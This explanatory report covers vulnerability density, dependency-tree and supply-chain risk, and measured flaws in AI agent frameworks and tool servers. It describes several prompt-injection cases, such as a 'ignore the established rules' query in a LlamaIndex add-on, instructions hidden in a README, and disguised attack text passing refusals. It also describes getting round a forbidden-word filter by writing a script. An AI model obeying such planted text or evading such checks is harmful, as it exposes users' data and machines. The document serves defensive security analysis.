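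Zimmermann, Nagappan and Williams (2010), in *Searching for a Needle in a Haystack*, studied Windows Vista, which had 66 reported vulnerabilities in more than 40 million lines of code. Across its binaries (compiled program files), the number of vulnerabilities had a rank correlation of 0.281 with lines of code and 0.276 with total complexity. Models built on such measures had a median precision of at best 0.67 but a median recall of only about 0.2, so they typically missed about four in five vulnerable binaries. A model that used only the list of components each binary relied on had a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.40. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that this list indicates what a binary does, such as connecting to the internet.

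The low correlations do not rule out V = d × L. Vista had one known vulnerability per 600,000 lines, so even if density were constant, a binary of 60,000 lines would have only about a one in ten chance of containing one. Most binaries, large or small, would have none. Chance therefore hides much of the effect of size in individual files or binaries, even if the effect is clear in totals for whole systems.

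Complexity adds little to a prediction of vulnerabilities based on size, because the two mostly rise together. A file with twice as many lines usually has about twice as many branches. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) separated their effects using 787,562 human-written functions, each paired with AI-generated versions. In the human-written Java, the correlation between cyclomatic complexity and the number of static-analysis defects was 0.49, but it fell to 0.13 after controlling for length. For security alerts, no measure of structure had a correlation above 0.21 in any language, whether people or AI had written the code. The study looked at single functions, so it could not detect flaws that arise when many functions or programs interact, which is where complexity might matter most for an agent.

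Other studies disagree about whether complexity and vulnerabilities are linked at all. The review *On the Relationship Between Software Complexity and Security* (Alenezi and Zarour, 2020) cites a Microsoft study that found no significant connection and a Firefox study that found a correlation slightly above 0.5. Shin, Meneely and colleagues cite work on 14 web applications in which the correlation varied greatly between projects. A vendor who knows the size of a new component would probably learn more from its change history than from its complexity score.

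### What changes the density

Programming language has a large effect on how many vulnerabilities a program has. C and C++ let a program read or write memory it should not access, and Rust prevents most such errors. Google reported in November 2025 that its engineers had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, and that they had found it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million historically in Android's C and C++ code. Memory-safety errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to less than 20% in 2025.

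Age could hardly explain a factor of 5,000, although people have had less time to find flaws in the newer Rust code. But the comparison covers only memory errors, so the density of all vulnerabilities must have fallen by less. Improta and colleagues found a smaller gap between languages when they counted all security alerts in human-written functions. At least one alert appeared in 8.9% of C functions, 5.6% of Python functions and 3.0% of Java functions. Buffer overflows and two related weaknesses accounted for 86% of the alerts in C.

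Agent software gains little from a move to Rust because much of it uses Python or JavaScript, which already prevent most memory errors. Neither language prevents a programmer from pasting a search term into an operating-system command, as the mail assistant's file-search server does. A low density of memory errors would therefore be weak evidence that the assistant has few vulnerabilities overall.

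Code also tends to improve with age as people find and repair its flaws. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) summarises a study by Ozment and Schechter of the operating system OpenBSD over 7.5 years and 15 releases. Reports of flaws in the original code became significantly less frequent, but the median flaw survived for at least 2.6 years. New code added new flaws, so the system as a whole did not necessarily get safer. Almost none of an AI assistant's code has been through this process of gradual repair.

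Careful review before release should lower the true density of vulnerabilities, though the studies above measure it only indirectly. Shin, Meneely and colleagues found that the number of developers who had changed a file was one of the best single predictors of vulnerabilities. This might mean that nobody felt responsible for the whole file, or that many people work on the files that matter most.

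Exposure may matter more than any of these. *Approximating Attack Surfaces with Stack Traces* (2015) used crash records to estimate which Windows 8 binaries lay on the attack surface. These made up 48.4% of the binaries and contained 94.6% of the known vulnerabilities, about 19 times as many per binary as the rest. Crash records tend to pick out faulty code, and researchers search hardest where outsiders can get in, so the true difference in density is probably smaller. Still, applying an average density to the mail assistant will probably give too low an estimate, because so much of its code handles text from strangers.

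### Known flaws depend on who is looking

The main confound in all CVE-based studies is search effort, because people find more flaws in code they search more. The known density of flaws is roughly the true density multiplied by the share that people have found and reported, and that share varies widely. From 2010 to 2020, the US National Vulnerability Database listed 153 CVEs for OpenSSL, six for its fork LibreSSL and one for another fork, BoringSSL. Yet when Blessing and colleagues checked the two forks for 59 flaws, they found 44 in LibreSSL and 35 in BoringSSL. Comparing the three libraries by their CVE totals would therefore have been badly misleading.

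CVE counts also depend on reporting policy, so a project that reports every minor flaw can look less secure than one that reports almost nothing. Blessing and colleagues left Android out of their comparison because its CVEs had a median severity of 7.2 out of 10, against 5.0 for encryption libraries, which they took as a sign that Android reported mainly its serious flaws. They also found only one CVE in the history of cryptlib, a widely used encryption library.

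Popularity is hard to separate from size. *Tracing Vulnerabilities in Maven* (2025) compared Java projects that had CVEs with projects that had none. On a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means complete separation, the two groups differed by 0.474 in stars (users' bookmarks on GitHub) and 0.452 in lines changed. If one project were picked at random from each group, the one with CVEs would have more stars about 74% of the time. Popular projects attract both researchers and contributors, so they may have more known flaws and more code even if size has no effect on the density of flaws.

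This confound can bias the scaling exponent in either direction. If larger programs are also more famous, researchers search them more, and the number of flaws seems to grow faster than the code. But a fixed team of researchers can read a small library much more thoroughly than an operating system, which makes the vulnerability density of large programs look too low. This could explain part of the gap between Tomcat and Windows.

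Researchers can reduce the problem by running one scanner over all the code, as GitHub and Improta et al. did, or by checking several versions against one list of flaws, as Blessing et al. did with the copies of OpenSSL. However, scanner alerts are not confirmed vulnerabilities, and a list of known flaws still depends on where people looked.

New software can have more undiscovered flaws than known ones. Blessing and colleagues found that the median vulnerability in three encryption libraries remained exploitable for 4.18 years before a patch. Suppose the mail assistant is a year old and people find its flaws at a steady rate that gives the same median. They would have found about 15% of them so far, so the 10 known flaws would imply about 65 in total. The assistant would then have 0.65 flaws per thousand lines, even though its known density of 0.1 is half that of the old program. If AI tools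 have already searched the assistant thoroughly, the total could be much closer to 10.

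## Do deeper dependency trees bring more exploitable flaws?

The mail assistant's 100,000 lines are only part of the code it runs, because its packages depend on other packages. Deeper dependency trees bring more known flaws, but a program can usually reach only a minority of them. A malicious release is more dangerous in this respect because its code can run as soon as someone installs the package.

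A direct dependency is a package that a program's developers list themselves. A transitive dependency is installed because another package needs it. In the file-search server, the PDF extractor is a direct dependency and the decompression package is a transitive one. Package managers, such as pip for Python and npm for JavaScript, read each package's list of dependencies and download the whole tree.

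A damaged PDF from a stranger can trigger a flaw in the decompression package only if the server calls the extractor and the extractor calls the flawed function. To fix the flaw, the decompression package's author has to publish a new version, the extractor has to accept it, and the server has to install it.

A malicious release can do harm even if the application never calls its code. If an attacker takes over the package author's account and publishes a version that steals passwords, the theft can happen during installation, before the assistant has opened any file. Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Small World with High Risks* that npm packages can run scripts at installation with the user's permissions, and that each package has the full privileges of the application that loads it. A package five levels down the dependency tree can therefore do as much damage as one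 the vendor chose.

### The odds if flaws were independent

Suppose each package has a 1% chance of containing a known flaw, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n packages has a flaw is 1 − 0.99^n, which is 39% for 50 packages and 95% for 300. If the program can reach only 5% of such flaws, the chance that a package has a reachable flaw is 0.05%, and the chance that at least one of 300 packages does is about 14%.

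Depth matters, though it isn't in the formula, because deep trees are usually large. Mir, Keshani and Proksch (2023), in *On the Effect of Transitivity and Granularity on Vulnerability Propagation*, studied packages from Maven, the main repository for Java. Among packages that could call flawed code, those with three levels of dependencies had a median of 24 dependencies, and those with six or more levels had a median of 147. If each dependency has a 1% chance of containing a known flaw, the chance of at least one is 21% for the shallower trees and 77% for the deeper ones.

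Real flaws are far from independent. In *Demystifying the Vulnerability Propagation and Its Evolution via Dependency Trees*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2022) worked out the trees of nearly 11 million npm package versions. About 25% had a known flaw somewhere in their tree, and those had 3.97 flawed packages on average, which is nearly one per version overall. If these were scattered at random, about 63% of versions would have at least one. They cluster partly because some trees are much larger than others, and partly because the same few packages repeatedly appear together.

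So for a given average number of flaws, the formula overstates the chance that a program has any. It also leaves out how many programs one flaw can affect. Liu and colleagues found 25 CVEs that each reached more than 10,000 libraries or 100,000 versions. A company with 20 assistants built on the same agent framework is about as likely to inherit a flaw from it as a company with one, but if it does, it has 20 programs to repair.

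### How far known flaws spread

Even a short list of direct dependencies can lead to a large tree. According to Zimmermann and colleagues, the average npm package had 1.3 direct dependencies in 2011 and 2.8 in 2018, when it also had about 80 transitive ones. Installing it meant trusting around 40 maintainers. For most of that period, between 30% and 40% of all packages relied on code with a published, unpatched flaw.

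They also found a correlation of 0.495 between the number of packages a package relies on and the number of vulnerabilities that affect it. Tree size therefore accounts for about a quarter of the variation in vulnerability counts. They acknowledge that some of this link is automatic, because each added dependency is another chance to include flawed code. The correlation doesn't show that an attacker can exploit the flaws.

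Liu and colleagues found that nearly 90% of the paths from a package to a flawed dependency were more than three steps long. This figure makes the flaws sound deeper than they are, because a package deep in the tree can have many paths leading to it. Each flawed package had about eight on average. A third of the affected versions had a flawed package among their direct dependencies, where their developers could easily have seen it.

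The best-known deep flaw was in Log4j, a Java logging library, and let attackers run code on other people's machines. Google (2021) counted 35,863 Maven packages that depended on the affected code, only about 7,000 of them directly. The flaw was more than one level down in more than 80% of the packages, five levels down in most, and nine levels down in some. When the CVE was corrected to cover only one of Log4j's two components, the total dropped to just over 17,000, about 4% of the Maven repository. The depth figures are based on the larger count.

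Depth delayed the repair because Java developers usually name an exact version of each dependency, so a fix often has to wait for one maintainer after another to update. Within a week, about 13% of the affected packages had a fixed version. For earlier critical flaws in Maven packages, the share ever fixed was 48%. In npm, developers more often accept a range of versions, so a fix can reach users the next time they build their software, and a malicious release can reach them just as fast.

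### How many of the flaws a program can reach

Mir and colleagues compared how many packages have a flawed dependency with how many use the flawed part of it. They mapped which functions could call which across the whole dependency tree of about 3 million package versions released between September 2021 and September 2022. They counted a function as flawed if a security patch had changed it.

About 40% of the versions had a known flaw in their dependency tree. Only 1.2% of those, or roughly 14,000, had a chain of calls that led to the flawed code. A scanner that checked only the list of dependencies would have flagged more than 80 times as many versions as the call analysis did.

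The ranking of flaws also changed. A flaw in the networking package Netty was in the trees of 142,177 versions, but only 90 could call it. One in dom4j, an XML package, was in fewer trees (47,820), but 1,438 versions could call it. Ten CVEs seemed to account for 66% of all affected versions, but that figure adds up the counts for each CVE, so it counts a version with two CVEs twice.

Reachable flaws were at shallower levels of the dependency tree than the npm paths would suggest. Checking direct dependencies alone was enough to find 56% of the versions that could call flawed code, and checking the top three levels found 94%. On this evidence, a package five levels down adds much less risk from ordinary flaws than a direct dependency, because the chain of calls can end at each extra step.

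The 1.2% figure has errors in both directions. Mir and colleagues treated every non-private function as a possible starting point for a chain of calls, which raises the count. Their method needs a patch to locate the flawed function, so it would miss unpatched flaws. A flaw is reachable only if an attacker's data can travel along the chain of calls to it, and the existence of a chain doesn't show that it can.

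Newer studies of individual projects find a higher share. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) applied call analysis to 12 popular Go projects. Scanners had reported 121 vulnerabilities, and 31 (26%) remained after this analysis. Go suits this method because its vulnerability database names the affected functions, which most advisories do not.

The answer also depends on the tool. *FIKA* (2026) compares its own call analysis with Semgrep, a code scanner, on seven modules of two Java projects. Semgrep had labelled nine flaws reachable because the code matched a precise pattern, and FIKA found reachable calls for all nine. For 18 more that Semgrep had labelled reachable without such a pattern, FIKA found only five reachable calls. It found another nine among 95 flaws that Semgrep had left undetermined. (These totals count a flaw once for each module that contains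 it.)

The table applies these shares to the earlier example, in which each package has a 1% chance of a known flaw.

| Share of flaws the program can reach | Chance of a reachable flaw, 50 packages | Chance of a reachable flaw, 300 packages |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 39% | 95% |
| 26% (the Go projects) | 12% | 54% |
| 5% (the example) | 2.5% | 14% |
| 1.2% (the Maven packages) | 0.6% | 3.5% |

The Maven share is for package versions rather than flaws, so the last row is only a rough guide. Still, a program with 50 packages and the Go share is more likely to have a reachable flaw than one with 300 packages and the Maven share, so the number of packages alone is a poor guide to exploitable flaws. Agent frameworks may be harder to analyse than either group because they often choose which tool to run by name at runtime, and call analysis can miss these calls.

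### What happens when developers remove unused code

Programs with large dependency trees differ from programs with small ones in many other ways, so removing code from a single program, as with the trimmed copies of OpenSSL, is a better test of cause and effect. Azad, Laperdrix and Nikiforakis did this with four PHP web applications in *Less is More* (2019). They recorded which server code ran while they used the applications, then deleted the rest (called debloating). The applications still worked with 46% less code and half their original cyclomatic complexity. The deleted code included the locations of dozens of past vulnerabilities.

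This is good evidence that unused features add exploitable flaws to web applications, where an attacker can often request a page that ordinary users never open. It applies less well to an unused function deep in a dependency tree, which an attacker may have no way to call. The method also removes the code for any feature that nobody used during the recorded test, even if a customer needs it.

Brown and Pande (2019), in *Is Less Really More?*, question a common way of measuring the security gain from debloating. Many debloating studies count gadgets, short pieces of existing code that an attacker who has exploited a memory error can string together to take control. Brown and Pande found that debloating could remove many gadgets and still leave enough to build an attack. In some cases it even introduced new gadgets useful to an attacker, because changing a program also changes its compiled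 instructions. Their objection applies to the gadget count, and debloating still removes any flaws in the code it deletes.

In *Machine Learning Systems are Bloated and Vulnerable*, Zhang, Alhanahnah and colleagues (2024) examined 15 machine-learning containers from the official TensorFlow, PyTorch and NVIDIA collections. A container bundles a program with everything it needs to run. Unused files made up as much as 80% of a container's size, and in the best case removing them eliminated nearly all the vulnerabilities that a scanner had reported.

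Such scanners mostly report a flaw if the affected package is present, whether or not the program calls it. The Maven results suggest that many of the removed flaws were never reachable, so the security gain was probably much smaller than the fall in the scanner's count. But debloating also protects a team from malicious updates to the packages it drops, a benefit the count does not include.

### The dependencies of agent software

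LiteLLM is a Python package that gives programs a single interface to many companies' models, and agent frameworks and tool servers often use it. In the package directory depscope, the *litellm* page lists 69 dependencies for one version from 2026, though that count may include optional ones. The *langchain-litellm* page, which covers a small package that connects LiteLLM to the LangChain framework, lists four dependencies, including LiteLLM.

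A developer who checks only those four might conclude that the connector adds little. If each package has a 1% chance of containing a known flaw, the chance of at least one flaw is about 4% across four packages and roughly 50% across about 70. These dependency totals are for individual packages, but a working agent's tree depends on which optional parts its developers install, so two products built on the same framework can have very different trees.

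### The LiteLLM compromise

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main repository for Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner in the project's build process that attackers had already compromised. They appear to have used stolen credentials to upload the packages, bypassing LiteLLM's normal release process. The malware collected passwords, cloud credentials and other keys and sent them to a server the attackers controlled.

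According to FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, the malware in version 1.82.7 ran only if a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy server, but version 1.82.8 added a file that Python runs every time it starts. Installing the package with pip was therefore enough to trigger the malware. An analysis of the calls in the assistant's own code would not have found a path to that file, because the assistant never had to call LiteLLM for it to run.

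FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* is an engineer's first-hand account of receiving the malware through a tool server. The engineer's code editor, Cursor, automatically started a little-used tool server using uvx, a launcher that downloads a server's dependencies when it runs the server. This server accepted any version of LiteLLM, so uvx fetched the malicious one minutes after its release, without any prompt injection. The engineer noticed only because a bug in the malware made it copy itself until the machine froze, with some 11,000 processes running.

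The published figures for the attack disagree:

| Account | Time the versions were available | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | Not given |
| FutureSearch | 46 minutes | 46,996 |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | Over 119,000 |

The last row comes from PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). PyPI runs the repository, so its figures are probably the best, but neither is a count of victims. One automated build can download a package many times, and someone who downloaded version 1.82.7 without loading the proxy server did not run the malware.

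FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depended directly on LiteLLM, and 2,054 of them (88%) allowed the malicious versions. The rest had pinned an exact safe version or set an upper limit that excluded the malicious ones. The count excludes anything that depended on LiteLLM through another package. Some of the 88% were still safe in practice, because a developer can keep a lock file that fixes the exact version of every package in the tree.

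PyPI recommends lock files and a "cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore releases less than, say, three days old. Since PyPI removed the malicious versions within hours, a three-day cooldown would have blocked them. But a cooldown also delays security fixes unless the developer makes an exception for them. A vendor that never updates its dependencies avoids malicious new releases but keeps every flaw in the versions it already has.

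Attackers compromised LiteLLM again on 21 October, even though its maintainers had strengthened their release process after March. LiteLLM (2026) reported that the project's own pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0. After the March attack, FutureSearch argued that Trusted Publishers, a PyPI feature that ties uploads to a project's release process, would have prevented it. LiteLLM had adopted the feature by October, but it can't help if the release process itself produces the malware. The official container image, which had been safe in March because it pinned its dependencies, also carried malware in October.

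The March attack was part of a campaign that also hit software unrelated to AI. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign from the security tool Trivy to a worm on npm, then to a second security tool, then to LiteLLM, and finally to the package telnyx. Any added package could have brought the same risk. Agent software may still be an attractive target, because it often runs in environments that contain keys for several model providers and for the user's own accounts.

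A later attack shows the benefit of depending on one fewer package. In May, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, including the official one from the AI company Mistral. LiteLLM connects to Mistral's models but was unaffected because it sends requests directly over the web instead of using Mistral's package. The mail assistant's vendor could also connect directly in simple cases, but would have to write and maintain that code itself. This example does not cover attacks on coding errors in LiteLLM itself.

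### Packages that coding models invent

Coding models can also add dependencies that don't exist. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, had 16 models write 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended were invented, compared with 21.7% for open models. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names.

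Trying to install a package whose name a model invented usually fails. But an attacker can run common coding requests through a model, collect the invented names and register malicious packages under them. This works only if the model invents the same names for other people, which it often does. When Spracklen and colleagues repeated a sample of the prompts ten times, 43% of the invented names appeared every time.

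If 5.2% of recommendations are invented and the errors are independent, a project with ten model-recommended packages has a 41% chance of including at least one invented name. The errors probably aren't independent, since a model is more likely to invent a package for an obscure task than for a common one. The chance of an attack is much lower, because an attacker must have registered that exact name. The models in the study are at least two years old, so current models may have quite different rates.

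The danger is greater if an agent installs packages without asking, because nobody sees the unfamiliar name first. A check that the package exists will succeed once an attacker has registered the name, and a three-day cooldown won't help if the attacker did so months earlier. Limiting the agent to packages the vendor has already approved would prevent the installation, but it would also give the agent less independence.

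## What flaws have been found in agent frameworks and tool servers?

Researchers have found tens of thousands of apparent flaws in agent frameworks and tool servers, and have confirmed about 500 by triggering them in tests. Most are errors that programmers also make in software for web shops and routers, such as pasting untrusted text into a command. An attacker's text often reaches the error by a less familiar route, since it may pass through a model or several tools first. It is still unclear whether this software has more flaws than ordinary software of the same size and age.

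### Familiar errors in published advisories

A security advisory is a public notice about a flaw in a particular package, and GitHub keeps a large database of them. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, searched the entries from January 2025 to January 2026 for words such as "llm", "openai" and "langchain". They found 295 advisories, which covered 133 packages and 99 types of weakness from the CWE list. These were the most common types:

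| Weakness | Advisories | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Code injection | 24 | The program runs an attacker's text as code |
| Command injection | 22 | The program puts an attacker's text into a command |
| Unsafe deserialization | 22 | The program rebuilds stored objects from untrusted data, which can make it run code |
| Operating-system command injection | 19 | The program puts an attacker's text into a command for the operating system |
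| Cross-site scripting | 19 | A page runs a script that an attacker has planted in it |
| Path traversal | 18 | A file name such as "../keys" leads outside the permitted folder |

Shifat and colleagues found no type of coding weakness specific to language models. The command injection in the mail assistant's file-search server would fit into this table. About two-thirds of the flaws were rated high or critical, and a fifth had no fix when the researchers collected the data.

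The kind of error seems to depend more on what a program does than on whether it involves AI. *Security in the Wild*, by Gomez-Rangel, Lee and Liu, collected 50 advisories up to June 2025, 21 on applications built around a language model and 29 on the engines that run models on a user's own hardware. The applications had typical web flaws, such as letting attackers plant scripts or send requests to internal addresses. All the memory errors were in the engines, which are partly written in C or C++.

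The keyword search by Shifat and colleagues also returned 35 advisories for packages with little connection to language models. The researchers excluded these, drew 100 at random from the other 260, and labelled them by hand using a list of ten risks from OWASP, a software security non-profit. The most common labels were "supply chain" (44 advisories), "excessive agency" (20), meaning a model has more autonomy or permissions than it should, and "prompt injection" (18). Thirty-seven advisories had multiple labels. In seven, a malicious prompt changed the model's output, the program did not check the output properly, and a tool with too many permissions acted on it.

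"Supply chain" here mostly seems to mean milder problems than the LiteLLM compromise. The weaknesses most often given the label were operating-system command injection (nine advisories) and missing authentication (six), which are ordinary errors in a package that other people's programs use. On that reading, almost any flaw in an agent framework could count as a supply-chain risk, so the 44% is weak evidence of how often attackers tamper with packages.

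### Could the records reveal a new kind of flaw?

The absence of new weakness types is weaker evidence than it seems, because whoever files an advisory picks the type from an existing list. Someone who found a new kind of error would probably choose the closest existing type, or none. In the collection by Gomez-Rangel and colleagues, 18 of the 50 advisories had no specific type.

Shifat and colleagues found prompt injection in 18 of their 100 hand-labelled advisories, but the CWE types most often assigned to those 18 were command injection and cross-site scripting. The CWE list has an entry for prompt injection, but it was not among the ten most frequent types in the 295 advisories.

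CVE labels can also mislead. *AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five coding agents and found 44 flaws, 12 of which have received CVE numbers. Six of the 12 are officially classified as "code injection". In one of these, the agent Roo-Code follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in a comment in a project's README file. An engineer who knew only the label would look for a line that runs untrusted text as code, and might not find one.

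OWASP's ten risks are also a fixed list, though Shifat and colleagues allowed a "miscellaneous" label for advisories that fitted none of them. *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications* (2025) sorts 221 flaws more finely, into 14 types and 15 root causes across seven components of an agent, but it also starts from flaws that somebody had already recognised.

The conclusion that nothing is new is well supported for coding errors. A program that passes a model's output straight to the operating system contains a mistake that programmers were making long before language models existed. The advisories are much weaker evidence about attacks that need no coding error, since people may not think to file an advisory for a program that works as intended.

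### Flaws that run through the model

Most flaws in AI software don't involve a model's behaviour. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) examined the descriptions, known exploits and patches of 2,888 vulnerabilities in 230 open-source components, and judged that a language model played a part in only 205, or 7%. In a typical case from the other 93%, an attacker sends a malicious file directly to the code that loads data, bypassing the model.

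The 7% could be too high or too low for agent software. It includes flaws where the model is the attack's entry point, a link in the middle or only the target, which was the most common role. Counting only flaws where the attack passes through the model would lower the figure. But the 230 components include data-science libraries and web servers, so the share for agent frameworks alone is probably higher. The sorting was also quick, at about five minutes per flaw.

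One of the 205 was in an add-on that answers questions about finance for LlamaIndex, a framework that connects models to data. When a user types a question, the model turns it into a database query and a function runs that query. An attacker can tell the model to ignore the established rules and use a particular query instead. The model outputs that query and the function runs it, because nothing between the model and the database checks what the query does. According to Ma and colleagues, this could let an attacker run code on the machine.

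Programmers can ordinarily prevent database injection by keeping the user's text separate from the query, so that the database treats it as data. This doesn't work here because the model writes the whole query. A fix has to limit what the query can do, for example by giving the function a database account that can only read certain tables.

Ma and colleagues asked AI coding agents to repair such flaws. For the LlamaIndex flaw, one agent wrapped the query in a function that marks text as a database query, which left the attack open. Another flaw was in Vanna, a library that draws charts by running model-written Python code. The agent blocked the attack but also blocked so many other kinds of code that normal charts stopped working. Incomplete repairs and broken features accounted for more than 70% of the failures among patches the agents managed to apply.

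The researchers could reproduce 101 of the 205 flaws, and 28 of these involved malicious prompts. The table shows how often three repair agents, all using GPT-5.2-Codex, succeeded on the first attempt. The last column gives the published totals minus the prompt flaws.

| Repair agent | Prompt flaws repaired | Other flaws repaired |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 8 of 28 (29%) | 46 of 73 (63%) |
| SWE-agent | 8 of 28 (29%) | 41 of 73 (56%) |
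| Aider | 5 of 28 (18%) | 34 of 73 (47%) |

This is fairly good evidence that prompt flaws are harder to repair than other flaws in the same kind of software, although 28 is a small number. The evidence is weaker for the paper's conclusion that flaws involving a model are harder to fix than conventional vulnerabilities. That conclusion compares OpenHands's 53% on all 101 flaws with its 72% on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of general software problems, not vulnerabilities. Five researchers also judged every patch for the 101 flaws by hand, which is probably a stricter standard than a benchmark's automatic tests. With the older model GPT-4o, SWE-agent scored about the same on both sets (22% and 23%).

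Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.2-Codex raised SWE-agent's successes on prompt flaws from two to eight. GPT-5.2-Codex is no longer a leading model either, so today's models may well do better. A stronger model would still need information about what the application is for. Vanna's purpose is to run model-written code, so somebody has to decide which code it should block.

### Flaws that need several tools

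Researchers who look for flaws in agents find them in nearly every application they test. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that reads the code of each tool and picks out those that pass their input to a risky operation, such as running a command. The program then works backwards to find other tools that could supply that input. It writes a prompt that reliably makes the agent use the tools in sequence, then sends attack text along the chain and checks whether the harmful effect occurs.

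Wu and colleagues ran ChainFuzzer on 20 popular open-source agent applications with a total of 998 tools. They confirmed 365 flaws in 19 of the applications, and 302 of these (82.74%) involved more than one tool. In one example, a user asks an agent to find a patch for a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a result, saves it as a file and runs it. Each tool works as intended, but whoever controls the downloaded page also controls the program the agent runs.

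Fixing the 302 flaws would probably take fewer than 302 separate repairs, because the count partly reflects different routes to the same tool. ChainFuzzer identified 199 dangerous tools, so many of the 365 flaws must share a final tool with another. A good check at that tool might close several flaws at once, just as one defence could close many of the mail assistant's leak routes.

The danger also depends on who the attacker is. In 225 of the 365 cases (62%), the attack text came from a malicious user of the agent. That is a real danger for a service with many customers, because one of them could reach the company's machines or other people's data, but much less of one for an assistant that only its owner can instruct. In the other 140 cases, the text came from outside material such as a web page, and these are the attacks a stranger could use against the mail assistant.

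The model's refusals gave only limited protection. In a test on 100 of the confirmed flaws, plain attack text worked in 18% of trials and disguised versions in 89%. The tests used GPT-4o, and a newer model might refuse more often. But Wu and colleagues expect a stronger model to find more flaws because it would follow long chains of tools more reliably.

Lv and colleagues took a similar approach with their five coding agents but looked for a wider range of flaws, using conversations of up to five turns. One flaw was in Aider, an agent that edits code. An attacker writes a README that lists a cloud service's internal address as the location of documentation. When the user asks Aider to fetch the documentation, Aider asks for confirmation but doesn't check whether the address is internal. The user sees a request to open a documentation page, so has little reason to refuse.

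Both tests confirmed every flaw by triggering it, which is much stronger evidence than a scan, but their results still depend on what they were built to look for. ChainFuzzer covers five old types of flaw, so it could not have found a new type. The five coding agents tested may not be typical of agents in general, since their main purpose is to edit files and run programs.

### Alerts and confirmed flaws in tool servers

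Scans of tool servers cover far more software than these tests, but most of what they report is unconfirmed. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of evidence. A "candidate" is a possible path from an attacker's input to a dangerous operation. A "reported finding" adds a sketch of an attack and its expected effect. A "confirmed finding" is one whose effect an analyst has reproduced on an isolated machine.

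The scanner SCAN-MCP uses a language model to propose flaws and ordinary program checks to discard implausible ones. It reported 27,123 possible flaws in 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools. Analysts checked 150 reports from a sample of 100 servers and confirmed 124, or 83%. If that rate held across all the servers, they would have about 22,000 real flaws, or roughly two each.

The sample may not be typical, though. It had 1.5 reports per server, compared with 2.7 in the whole collection. Reports involving several tools made up 13% of the sample but 31% of the collection. The analysts confirmed 19 of the 20 such reports they checked, a high rate but from a small number. The true total could easily be several thousand above or below 22,000.

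In one type of multi-tool flaw, a server has one tool that writes files and another that runs commands but refuses any containing a forbidden word, such as the command for deleting files. An attacker uses the file-writing tool to put the forbidden command in a script, then has the other tool run it. That tool runs the script because it checks only the text of the request, which doesn't contain the forbidden word.

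Under the CVE rules this would probably count as a vulnerability, because the attacker gets around an explicit restriction. But a person who installs a tool for running commands has already accepted much of the danger, and a list of forbidden words isn't a strong defence. The example also shows why inspecting each tool separately isn't enough. In all 19 confirmed multi-tool cases, the harmful effect did not appear when the analysts called only the last tool.

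In *MCP-in-SoS*, Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026) ran static analysis on a smaller set of 222 Python servers, each with more than 100 stars on GitHub. The tools raised 15,962 alerts in total, with at least one for 191 of the servers (86%). The paper does not give the share of alerts that were real flaws.

Many of the alerts are probably false alarms. A language model drafted 54 of the search queries, and the researchers refined them until they ran without errors, which does not show that they detect real flaws. The most common alert, 30% of the total, was for missing authorization. That is serious on a server open to the internet but may be harmless on one that only accepts requests from its user's own computer.

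Dividing the findings by the number of programs shows how much the method affects the result:

| Method | Programs | Findings per program | Confirmed by triggering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis of Python tool servers | 222 | 72 | No rate given |
| SCAN-MCP's reported findings | 10,121 | 2.7 | 124 of 150 checked |
| ChainFuzzer on agent applications | 20 | 18 | All |
| AgentLens on coding agents | 5 | 8.8 | All |

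The first two rows both cover tool servers but differ by a factor of 27. The popular servers in the first row may be larger, but much of the gap probably comes from the looser standard for an alert. The evidence behind a headline that most tool servers are vulnerable could therefore be very different depending on which scan it cites.

Kumar and colleagues also argue that the weaknesses combine into chains that an attacker could follow. Among servers with alerts about tools, 87% also had alerts about access control or other parts of the protocol. This overlap is very weak evidence of chains, because alerts for missing authorization alone appeared on 154 of the 191 servers (81%), and almost any group of these servers would show a similar overlap.

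Live tests show what someone can reach from the internet today. A scan of the source code can't establish this, because the same program can be safe on a laptop and dangerous on a public server. *Exposed by Design* (2026) found that 91.8% of the servers it tested had no OAuth, a standard way to control who may connect. A server without OAuth may still ask for a key, so not all of these were open to everyone. It also found 687 tools that offered a way to run system commands without any access control.

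Many of these servers may be short-lived experiments. In the same study, 41.6% of the confirmed servers disappeared between two measurements about three days apart. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) classes more than half of 8,401 MCP projects as low-value or abandoned. Flaws in unused servers harm no one, so the share of flawed servers may be quite different from the share of users at risk. Results weighted by number of installations would be more useful, but none of these scans provides them.

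### More privileges than the tools need

A flaw does more harm if the faulty program has permissions it doesn't need. Many tool servers run on the user's computer as part of the agent, with all the agent's permissions. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola et al., 2026) explains that the protocol leaves it to the application to restrict these servers. A server that only looks up the weather may therefore be able to read the user's private keys.

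Bühler and colleagues worked out which permissions 296 popular servers actually need:

| Permission | Servers that need it |
|---|---|
| Connect to the network | 83.1% |
| Read environment variables, which often hold keys | 79.6% |
| Read files | 74.1% |
| Write files | 49.3% |

About a quarter of the servers don't need to read files, half don't need to write them, and only a small minority need to start other programs. Without a sandbox, an attacker who takes over any of these servers might still be able to do all three.

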